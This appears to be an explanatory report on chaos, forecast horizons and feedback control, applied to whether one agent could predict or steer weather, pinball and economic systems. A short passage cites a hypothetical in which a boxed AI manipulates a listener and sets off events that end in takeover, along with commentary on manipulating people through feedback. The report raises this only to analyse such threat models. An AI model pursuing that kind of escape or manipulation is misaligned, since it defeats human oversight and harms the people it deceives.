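# Whether one agent can model and control a chaotic, high-dimensional world: weather, supply chains, banks and markets

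## What it would take for one agent to model the world

Weather, supply chains, banking systems and markets each have very many parts, and a change in one part spreads to others. People forecast these systems every day, and governments, central banks and firms try to steer them. How well anyone could do either, given enough intelligence, is an old question. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and wrote that for it "nothing would be uncertain". The prospect of artificial intelligence far above the human level has revived the question. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intellect can foresee. The essay *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that an agent may be able to control what it cannot foresee.

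### State, dynamics and feedback

The state of a system is the full list of values that describes it at one moment, and its dimension is how many numbers that list needs. A swinging pendulum has dimension two, because its angle and speed are enough to describe it, while the atmosphere has a far larger dimension. The dynamics is the rule by which one state leads to the next. A rule is deterministic if the same state always leads to the same later states.

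In a linear system, the response is proportional to the cause, so one can work out the effects of two causes separately and add them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a stereo. At low volume, turning the knob two units adds twice as much sound as turning it one unit. If the knob is turned too far, the stereo starts to whistle and distort the sound. The response is then nonlinear, and one can no longer simply add the effects.

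A system has feedback when its output comes back as input, as when a large herd eats down its pasture and is smaller the next year. An agent can also supply feedback on purpose, by acting repeatedly on fresh measurements instead of following a plan fixed in advance. Engineers call this feedback control, and a thermostat is a simple example.

### Twenty steps of a chaotic system

One line of arithmetic has all of these features. The logistic map is a toy model of a population. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, the population as a share of the most the habitat can hold, and turns it into next year's number:

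x → 4x(1 − x)

The factor x represents breeding, and the factor (1 − x) represents crowding, which is the feedback. The state is a single number, so the system is one-dimensional. The rule is nonlinear, since doubling the starting value from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the result from 0.64 to only 0.96, and doubling it again to 0.8 lowers the result back to 0.64.

Now take two populations that differ only in the sixth decimal place, and apply the rule to both.

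| Step | First population | Second population | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026440 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.104005 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.908659 |

For ten years the two histories match to the nearest whole percent. By year 20 one population is near its maximum and the other is near extinction, although nothing random has happened. The gap doubles each year on average, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. That is enough to widen a gap of one millionth to the full range, after which it can't grow any further.

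Chaos is deterministic dynamics of this kind, in which small differences between states grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate of this growth. For this map it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step, and its inverse, the Lyapunov time, is about 1.4 steps. Differences grow fast when x is near 0 or 1 but shrink when it is near 0.5. In the example, the gap falls by more than two thirds between the second step and the third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, though scientists typically identify it by a positive Lyapunov exponent.

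The forecast horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. Measuring x to within a millionth gives a horizon of roughly twenty steps here. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely would add about ten steps.

### World models

A world model is anything an agent has that lets it predict the probable results of its actions. It could be a set of equations, a neural network or a manager's feel for the business. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the term precisely. For every state, action and possible next state, there is a true probability that taking the action in the first state leads to the next. A world model is any set of estimates of those probabilities that stays within a stated error.

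The actions matter in this definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a model organised around "what happens if I do this?" can concentrate on the futures that bear on a decision and leave out most of what an observer could record. How much of the world it must cover depends on its job. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks only for lasting, updatable representations of the things in "some slice of the world". But the same paper argues that a model that has to veto another AI's harmful outputs needs a wide slice, because it must forecast human society as well as physical objects. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is more cautious about social systems and recommends treating models of them as "bounded decision-support tools rather than social oracles". Supply chains, banks and markets are all at least partly social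 systems.

### When many copies make one agent

In this report, a single agent is a system that pools its observations in one model and acts on one objective. It can be a person, a ministry or a piece of software, and it can act in many places at once.

A team can formally be treated as one agent if its members share a single payoff and tell one another everything they observe, over channels that are, as *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) specifies, "free of noise, costs and delays". Such a team can achieve exactly what a central controller could if it received every observation and chose every action. Pynadath and Tambe proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) that planning for such a team is in the same computational complexity class as planning for one agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

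Pooling information is essential, as a small example in Garrido-Merchán (2026), *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows. A victim is behind the left or right door with equal chance. Two rescuers each get a private hint that is correct 80 percent of the time, and each must choose a door. Together they score 10 if both find the victim, lose 10 if both enter the empty room, and lose 20 if they split up. Rescuers who compare hints average 6 points. Those who cannot compare hints do best to ignore them and always take the same door, for an average of 0. If the penalty for splitting up is only 2, with the same goal and equally accurate hints, rescuers who cannot compare hints do best to follow their own, and they average 5.36.

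A planner can work around the lack of communication by giving each member a complete rule in advance, with an action for everything that member might see. But with three members, each with eight possible observations and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts 65,536 possible rules per member and about 280 trillion combinations for a single step.

So a million AI copies with one objective and one shared, continually updated store of information make a single agent. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a company of this sort. A central model sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, so that the firm can run "as the product of a single mind". (The essay is frank about being speculation, and puts 25 percent on this being roughly how such firms will work.)

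Copying a model is not enough to make the copies one agent, though, because two copies with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may work under different instructions and remember different conversations. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and warns that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) has a more permissive test, which counts a group as one collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The members need not pool what they know. The stricter definition suits this question better, since the dispute is over how much one model can hold.

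### Path, probabilities and control

"Handling" a chaotic system can mean several things, and the logistic map is simple enough to show them side by side.

An agent might want to predict the exact path, such as the value of x at step 40. Measurements accurate to a millionth are not precise enough for that.

The agent might settle for useful probabilities. Over a long run, the map spends about 20 percent of its steps below 0.1, another 20 percent above 0.9, and only 6 percent between 0.45 and 0.55. These shares are the same for almost every starting value, so a forecaster who can no longer predict the path can still give them, and people can plan around them. Weather forecasting falls between predicting a single path and giving long-run shares. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia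 of Philosophy is discussing such forecasts when it calls the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable "a myth".

The agent might instead want to keep the system near a goal. The map has a resting point at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but the point is unstable, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, then 0.04. The agent can wait until x drifts within 0.01 of the resting point, which happens at about one step in seventy, and then add a small push at each step equal to twice the deviation it has just measured. Without a push, x would go from 0.76 to 0.7296. A push of 0.02 brings it to 0.7496 instead, and the next corrected step lands at 0.7499994. With an instrument accurate only to 0.001, the agent can hold x within about 0.002 of the goal for as long as it keeps measuring, while the same instrument would allow a forecast of about ten steps. Experimenters have used small pushes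 of this type to steady chemical oscillations and heart tissue.

The toy case is easy because the agent can change the state directly, knows how the map behaves near the goal, and aims for a state the system would stay in on its own if nothing disturbed it.

### The argument

The case against a single all-steering agent goes as follows.

1. Steering the world in detail requires predicting it.
2. Predicting it requires an accurate model of its state and dynamics.
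3. Large coupled systems cannot be modelled that well, because they are chaotic, too large, poorly observed, hard to compute or responsive to forecasts.
4. So no single agent can steer them in detail.

"In detail" limits the conclusion. It leaves open whether an agent could hold some broad quantity, such as inflation, near a target.

The best formal support for premises 1 and 2 comes from Richens and colleagues. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in a row, and whose chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible. Offer this agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Because it is competent, its choice carries information about which goal is likelier to come off. Enough questions of this sort let an outsider read the world's transition probabilities off the agent's choices. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error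 is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is about 0.11 for a transition with even odds and an agent that manages 51 sub-goals at 90 percent of the best possible rate. It falls to about 0.011 at 5,001 sub-goals. Any agent that succeeds at long tasks across a wide range of goals therefore has an accurate world model in its behaviour, whether or not its builders put one there. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the next state can be perfect without having learned anything about the probabilities.

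Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions. The model they recovered grew more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent still failed some goals completely. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible, and rules that never change. An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), is often cited for premise 2, but Richens and colleagues read it as showing only that a good regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

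Their paper also includes a version of Premise 3. The limits they list on learning a model of the real world include its openness and unpredictability, scarce data, and the "curse of dimensionality", the explosion in the number of possible states as the dimension rises. They conclude that where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes, only as fast as the results of its actions arrive.

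Critics mostly dispute premise 1. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which is chaotic but can be forced to stand upright by rapid vibration. The paper also adopts the motto "What we cannot predict, we shall control", which it credits to John von Neumann.

Premise 3 bundles together obstacles of very different kinds. Nine cases make it possible to look at them more or less separately.

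- Pinball shows chaos almost by itself, in a machine with few parts and familiar physics.
- The atmosphere adds a wide range of scales, so that errors in small eddies spread upward into whole weather systems.
- The climate shows what remains uncertain when a forecaster gives up on particular days and asks only for averages.
- Any agent inside the world it models faces a limit of size, since it must be smaller than that world, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out.
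- National supply networks show missing data, because figures for whole industries hide which firm depends on which.
- The Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, shows how delays turn sensible-looking orders into wild swings.
- Bank networks show that even complete data on who owes what to whom may fail to settle which banks default.
- Markets respond to forecasts, because traders act on a prediction and so move the price it was about.
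- Economic planning shows the difficulty of gathering in one place what millions of separate decision makers know.

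## Pinball: how chaos limits every forecaster

Some pinball tables have three round disks near the top, and a ball that gets between them bounces from one to another before it drops. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how many of those bounces anyone could predict. To favor the forecaster, he assumed a flat table without friction, perfectly circular disks, a ball that never loses speed and unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, the ball's path can be calculated with school geometry.

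### Twelve bounces

Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. On a disk of radius R, those directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so tilting the surface turns the outgoing path by twice the tilt, and the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

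d × 2L/R

Heninger takes 2 centimetres for R and 5 centimetres for L, so each bounce multiplies the distance between the two balls by five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about a millimetre after ten bounces and to 2.4 centimetres after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it.

Five is an underestimate because the calculation ignores how far apart the paths already were and how fast they were spreading before each bounce. For a ball going straight back and forth between two such disks, the exact figure is about 6.9, which would reduce the number of bounces from twelve to ten.

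Shrinking the starting error from the size of an atom to a ten-millionth of that would let a forecaster predict only about ten more bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact position means a less exact velocity, would alone permit an error about that small for a pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. The principle therefore doesn't establish Heninger's claim that a launcher can't start with an error smaller than an atom. The launcher would probably run into trouble well before reaching the limit set by the principle, though, because the atoms in the ball and the disks never stop jiggling.

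### The horizon formula

If an error starts at size ε and grows at the Lyapunov exponent λ, it is about ε·e^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance η. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(η/ε)

*Learning to Predict Chaos* (Vejendla, 2025) derives the formula for machine-learning forecasters, where ε is the model's own one-step error. Errors in the world model therefore shorten the forecast horizon in the same way as measurement errors.

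For Heninger's table, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the formula gives these horizons.

| Accuracy of the launch | Bounces foreseen |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Making the launch five times more accurate lets a player predict exactly one more bounce (ln 5 / ln 5), wherever on the table they start. A player accurate to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might out-predict people at around eight bounces if it could design sharper cameras or more precisely machined balls. The room for improvement is real but limited, because predicting 24 bounces instead of 12 would require a starting error about four thousand times smaller than a proton.

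### How far learned forecasts reach

Researchers have spent years trying to reduce ε with machine learning. They usually score a forecast by its valid prediction time, which is how long it stays within a set distance of the truth, measured in Lyapunov times. The usual test system is Lorenz-63, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection.

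Forecasting a low-dimensional chaotic system from noise-free data is close to a solved problem. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, simulated Lorenz-63 with 512-bit numbers and rounded the results to the usual 64 bits. They then used ordinary least squares to fit a polynomial that predicts each state from the one before. With about 33,000 observations, the forecasts stayed within half a standard deviation of the truth for an average of 36 Lyapunov times over 100 runs. The best earlier learned forecasts stayed accurate for 13, and a conventional solver given the true equations and the same rounded starting point stayed accurate for 35.

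These results fit the horizon formula well. A 64-bit number has a relative error of about 2⁻⁵², so the formula gives ln(0.5 × 2⁵²), or about 35 Lyapunov times. When Schötz and Boers rounded the data to 32 bits, the forecasts held for about 16 Lyapunov times, and the formula gives 15. At both precisions, the fitted polynomial was so close to the true dynamics that nearly all the error came from rounding the data. When they kept all 512 bits, the forecasts held for 105 Lyapunov times, and the limit was then probably the degree of the polynomial, which they had capped at 16.

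But nobody can measure a real system to fifteen digits, and real systems also undergo random disturbances. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran Lorenz-63 three times from exactly the same starting point, with a little noise added along the way. With 1 percent noise, the three runs soon diverged. With 10 percent, they write, prediction beyond one Lyapunov time "becomes hopeless". Better instruments can't help much with this, because the disturbances occur after the measurement.

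The number of variables is a further difficulty. Schötz and Boers also matched a conventional solver on Lorenz-96, a system with an adjustable number of variables, but they tried only five to nine variables and worked at 32-bit precision. Their method needs a coefficient for every product of variables up to some degree. That means 969 coefficients for three variables up to degree 16, but about 350 billion for a hundred variables, even stopping at degree 8.

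Other tests provide less data. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Yao and Jiang (2026) built a forecaster called PAC-LLM around two layers of GPT-2, an old language model. They trained it on 30,000 points from each system. At test time it received only 30 points from a new starting position, spanning about one Lyapunov time, and forecast the next 300. A forecast counted as valid until its cumulative percentage error passed 30%.

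| System | Variables | PAC-LLM | Best of nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 3 | 4.57 | 3.40 |
| Rössler | 3 | 9.53 | 7.80 |
| Chua | 3 | 8.50 | 8.29 |
| Lorenz-96 | 8 | 1.77 | 1.53 |

The scores are valid prediction times, measured in Lyapunov times. The Rössler score is close to the test's maximum of ten, so it may understate what the model can do. The language model seems to contribute little. When Yao and Jiang replaced it with a small network that worked directly on the numbers and was trained from scratch, the Lorenz-63 score fell only to 4.12 and the Rössler score hardly changed.

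Results on a broad collection of systems are more modest. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting points each. The forecasters saw about three Lyapunov times of history and had to predict the next five. The best method, which blends past transitions and needs no training, stayed within the error threshold for just over one Lyapunov time on average. That threshold is stricter than some other papers use, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 4.57 or the 36.

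Several groups have built foundation models to forecast chaotic systems, which they train on a large collection of time series and then apply to new systems without retraining. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, trained one on about 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems and tested it on 9,300 others. After 128 steps, its average percentage error was about 69 on a scale that goes up to 200. Panda, an earlier model trained on the same collection, had roughly the same error, and ChaosNexus improved on it mainly in long-run statistics. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Panda followed a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles and then diverged from it, while the general-purpose model Chronos-2 did poorly even over short stretches.

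Predicting a system's long-run statistics is a separate skill from predicting its path, and a forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. Durstewitz and colleagues ran a set of foundation models for 10,000 steps. Chronos, Panda and most of the others settled on a constant value or a repeating cycle, which a chaotic system never does. Only DynaMix kept the right long-run pattern, though Durstewitz and Hemmer built it and so are not neutral judges. Its success does not seem to depend on scale, since it has 0.01 percent as many trainable parameters as Chronos and learned from only 34 systems. An even simpler model, in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026), reproduced all the Lyapunov exponents of a ten-variable system it had never seen, including those for both directions in which errors grow. Such a model still can't predict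 the system's path past the horizon, but it can estimate how often the system will visit each region.

### A ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson conclude from examples like pinball that chaos limits how much intelligence can help an agent. To act skilfully, an agent must usually predict what would follow from each of its options. In a chaotic system, those predictions fail after a certain time, and greater precision extends that time only logarithmically. Past that point, extra intelligence helps any agent very little.

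A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Most people learn as children to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can do much better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on the best humans, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. In pinball, neither humans nor machines can plan a shot through more than a few chaotic bounces. The page also describes a kind of story about superintelligence in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in the AI taking over. Such a plan requires accurate predictions at every step, and at least one step will involve a chaotic system.

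Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict a chaotic system's statistics when it can't predict the path. They add that for some systems it can't predict the statistics either. In some of these, the statistics drift unpredictably. Others have several regimes, and the one they settle into depends on how they start.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that human brains are partly chaotic. According to AI Impacts, the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is typically less than a second, so even a near-perfect simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the person. They infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some expect. Commenters on their essay were unconvinced, since people manipulate one another all the time without simulating anyone's neurons. A persuader can watch how the listener reacts and adjust.

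The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related claim in 2022. As AI Impacts summarises it, detailed prediction is possible for short-term goals, so a great deal of skill is useful, while for long-term goals the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb, which take less skill to master. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and they take this to mean that intelligence matters more in jobs with short horizons. If so, an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who has AI advisers for the shorter-term tasks.

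Heninger thinks this argument is partly right but doubts most of its details. The length of the horizon matters less than how chaotic the system is over that time. Rules of thumb can also be very hard to discover and use well, so the skill needed for the best possible performance may not fall, even though each additional bit of intelligence brings less benefit. The Swedish data would look the same if chief executives needed charisma as well as intelligence and few candidates had a lot of both. Heninger also thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

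### What the critics reply

One objection is that the argument proves too much. If superintelligent planning were impossible because chaos is common and prevents the predictions that plans need, human planning would be impossible too, and humans plan fairly well. Heninger and Johnson can answer that they claim only that some skills have ceilings. But to conclude that a superintelligence could not far outdo us, one would also need to show that those ceilings are close to the human level, and the argument doesn't show this.

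To reach that conclusion, someone would have to show that humans have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Nobody has, and it would be a strange result, since most people expect science to keep making progress. Work on Lorenz-63, which may be the most studied chaotic system, provides a little evidence against it. The best learned forecasts for that system had not got past 13 Lyapunov times. Schötz and Boers point out that a version of their method using only ordinary 64-bit arithmetic reaches 21, and that anyone could have run it at any time in almost two decades.

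A capable agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts. In Heninger's own account of expert pinball, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. Engineers do something similar when they put a moving part on a track. AI Impacts acknowledges that fewer systems will prove truly unpredictable than are chaotic, because people can sometimes engineer the chaos away or control it.

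### Steering without seeing far ahead

Control is possible because an agent that keeps measuring needs to predict only as far as its next correction. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a general method for controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable, so it passes near each one from time to time without staying. The controller selects one of these paths and estimates from past data how deviations from it grow and how they respond to a small change in some adjustable setting. When the system comes close to the path, the controller changes the setting slightly so that the next state lands where deviations shrink on their own, and it repeats this on every cycle.

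The population map from the first section, x → 4x(1 − x), shows how small the changes can be. Suppose a manager can't add or remove animals, but can alter the breeding rate, which is the 4. Near the resting point at 0.75, each deviation doubles and changes sign at the next step, while raising the breeding rate by 1 raises the next population by about 0.19. If the population is 0.76, it would next fall about 0.02 below the resting point, so the manager should raise the rate by 0.02/0.1875, or about 0.107, which is less than 3 percent. The next population is then 0.7491, and one more adjustment brings it to 0.7500.

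The vibrated pendulum works on a different principle, and needs no measurements at all. If the pivot of an ordinary rigid pendulum shakes up and down fast enough, the pendulum will stand on end. A leaning pendulum leans slightly further when the pivot is near the top of its stroke, which is also when the shaking pushes it back toward upright. The pushes that right it therefore slightly outweigh the ones that topple it. For a weight on a light rod of length l, with the pivot moving a distance a either side of its middle position, the condition is

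(aω)² > 2gl

where ω is the angular frequency of the shaking and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10-centimetre pendulum shaken by 1 centimetre each way needs about 22 shakes a second. The shaking changes the dynamics so that small errors near upright die away, and there is nothing left for a controller to track.

Where an agent does have to track the system, there is an exact minimum for how much it must learn at each step. Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem, and two pairs of them, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published influential versions in 2004. It applies to linear systems, in which a deviation along certain directions grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. These factors are the eigenvalues, and a direction is unstable if its eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. A controller can stabilise the system only if the number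 of bits it receives per step, r, satisfies

r > sum of log₂|aᵢ| over the unstable eigenvalues aᵢ

An example with a single unstable direction shows why. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width w. One step later, the interval has stretched to width a × w. A message of r bits can pick out one of 2^r equal parts, which narrows the interval to width a × w / 2^r. The controller's uncertainty shrinks only if 2^r is larger than a.

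With Heninger's fivefold growth, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. Two bits are too few, because they divide the uncertainty by four while the bounce multiplies it by five. Three bits divide it by eight, which is enough. So is alternating between two and three. (With the exact growth of 6.9 for a ball going back and forth between two disks, the minimum is about 2.8.)

Forecasting a thousand bounces takes about as much information as keeping the ball going for a thousand bounces, some 2,300 bits. The forecaster would need all of it at the start, which means measuring the ball's position to about 700 decimal places, but the controller can collect it a few bits at a time. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre supplies more than seven bits each time it locates a ball that could be anywhere in a 2-centimetre range.

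All this assumes that the controller can nudge the ball after every bounce, precisely and in the right direction. A real player has flippers at the bottom of the table and can shove the machine a little, but cannot correct the ball between the disks. The theorem also sets no limit on the strength of the nudge, but in practice there always is one. If a nudge can shift the ball by at most 1 millimetre at the next disk, the controller has to correct each deviation before it exceeds a quarter of a millimetre. Once a deviation is larger than that, the next bounce adds more to it than the nudge can take away, however well the controller has measured the ball.

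## The atmosphere: forecasting a system with many scales

A pinball player can foresee one more bounce each time they make the launch five times more accurate. Weather forecasters may not get such steady gains, because the atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts a few centimetres across to storms a thousand kilometres wide, and errors grow faster in the small motions than in the large ones. Each time forecasters extend their measurements to smaller eddies, they gain less time than before, and all the gains together may add up to only a week or two.

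### Why each improvement buys less time

Edward Lorenz made this argument in 1969, six years after publishing the three equations of Lorenz-63. Those equations can't reproduce the effect because they don't describe how motions of different sizes affect one another. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) retells the argument. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. An error that starts in one eddy soon grows as large as it can there. By then it has begun to disturb larger eddies, and it goes on to disturb the cloud and eventually the whole low-pressure system.

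A weather model divides the air into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. In an example from Palmer, observations are perfect, so the boxes are the only source of error, and the model gives good forecasts for seven days. A bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. If errors in the eddies that only the new model can represent grow twice as fast as errors in the smallest eddies the old model could represent, the new model's forecasts stay good for only three and a half days longer. Halving the width again adds half that, or one and three-quarter days.

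| Width of boxes | Days of good forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 |
| 5 km | 10.5 |
| 2.5 km | 12.3 |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 |
| 0.6 km | 13.6 |
| Infinitely small | 14 |

In a system like pinball, every row would add the same amount. In the atmosphere the gains shrink, but each halving of the boxes' width still takes about eight times as much computing, because every layer of air has four times as many boxes and the model must take time steps half as long.

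The ratio of one half is only an illustration. To estimate the real ratio, meteorologists use the wind's energy spectrum, which gives the amount of kinetic energy at each scale. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of an eddy halves, and let E(k) be the energy at that wavenumber. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, point out that only one combination of the two has the units of time:

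τ ∝ (k³E(k))^(−1/2)

This is roughly how long an eddy takes to turn over and pass its error on to eddies twice its size. If E falls off as k^(−5/3), τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the eddy size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, and the series 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddy. If E falls off as k^(−3), τ is the same at every scale. Each halving then adds the same amount of time, so the forecast range has no finite limit.

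The real atmosphere has both slopes. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) gives an exponent of about −3 at the scale of large weather systems and about −5/3 at the next scales down, so the gains should shrink most once a forecaster reaches the smaller scales. They may shrink somewhat before that. When Leung and colleagues simulated pairs of two-dimensional flows with an exponent close to −3, the times still fell by about 15 percent with each halving.

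Shen and colleagues think the argument is weaker than its reputation. Lorenz's 1969 model covers 21 scales, from 38 metres to 40,000 kilometres, and gives a limit of 16.8 days at the largest. But the model is linear, and the times it produces don't shrink by a constant ratio. Their sum also depends on how the scales are divided. If the wavenumbers increase in equal steps instead of doubling, the same formula gives a sum that grows without limit. These objections weaken the case for the numerical limit more than for the mechanism behind it, since modern physics-based models also show tiny errors growing very fast at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

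### Whether the limit is absolute

If the argument is right, any error in the starting state, however small, would ruin the forecast within a fixed time, even though the equations of fluid flow are deterministic.

*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) tied this strict limit to a question that was then open: whether three-dimensional flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, always stay smooth. As long as a flow stays smooth, a forecast can remain good until any chosen date if its starting error is small enough. If some flows don't stay smooth, that guarantee doesn't hold in general, but this alone doesn't show that the weather ever behaves this way.

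*Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) disputes the connection between this unpredictability and non-unique solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, because the same kind of unpredictability appears in two dimensions, where those equations have a unique solution for every starting state. The paper traces it instead to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction) and can have many solutions from one starting state. It also cites simulations of a simplified model of turbulence in which the jiggling of molecules alone made the outcome random.

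The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster. Leung and colleagues show that in two dimensions, where forecasts of any length are mathematically possible, forecasts still have a finite limit unless the forecaster resolves the flow down to the scale at which viscosity smooths it out. In air, that means resolving eddies of about a millimetre all around the planet.

### Where the two weeks came from

The familiar two-week forecasting limit is older than Lorenz's argument. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and four colleagues reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on the feasibility of observing the whole atmosphere. They put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

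Charney's group used the method that Lorenz (1982) describes as common practice. Researchers run a model twice from slightly different starting states, treat one run as the truth and the other as the forecast, and measure how fast the two separate. In the model the group considered most realistic, built at the University of California, Los Angeles, errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in fourteen days.

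*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) quotes other runs from the same report, in which all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* describes a similar experiment at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, where the error levelled off after three to four weeks. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" and was reluctant to name a maximum. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, because both extrapolate an observed pattern and neither is a law of physics.

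Later work changed the figure only a little. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists the main estimates. One group found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's size would keep forecasts for the middle latitudes skilful for about 15 days. In models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds, pairs of runs with nearly identical starting conditions stopped resembling each other after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these experiments assume that the model behaves like the atmosphere.

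Errors in the large-scale pattern still limit today's forecasts more than butterflies do. Observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, so forecasters start out knowing almost nothing about the smallest motions, and Palmer notes that errors there are already nearly as large as they can get. Large-scale errors still have room to grow, and Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that they dominated in ensembles of simulations of two winter storms. Better knowledge of the large-scale pattern can therefore still extend forecasts by several days.

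### Forecasting with fifty futures

To forecast the chance of rain, meteorologists run a model repeatedly, typically 50 times, and call the set of runs an ensemble. Many weather services also randomly vary the formulas that represent clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid boxes, a practice that began in 1999.

The spread of an ensemble shows how predictable the atmosphere is, which varies a lot from day to day. A forecaster can trust the 50 runs further ahead when they stay close together, but no single run deserves much confidence if they scatter within days. The average of an ensemble keeps some skill for up to about 23 days, according to Vonich and Hakim, because random errors partly cancel. But the average is smoother than any real weather map, and much of its late skill comes from slow influences such as the ocean.

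Probabilities are often enough for deciding what to do. Palmer describes relief agencies that used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine. They now set a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability passes it. If sending supplies costs one million dollars and their early arrival would prevent five million dollars of harm in a disaster, sending them is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 20 percent.

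### Weather models that learn from the past

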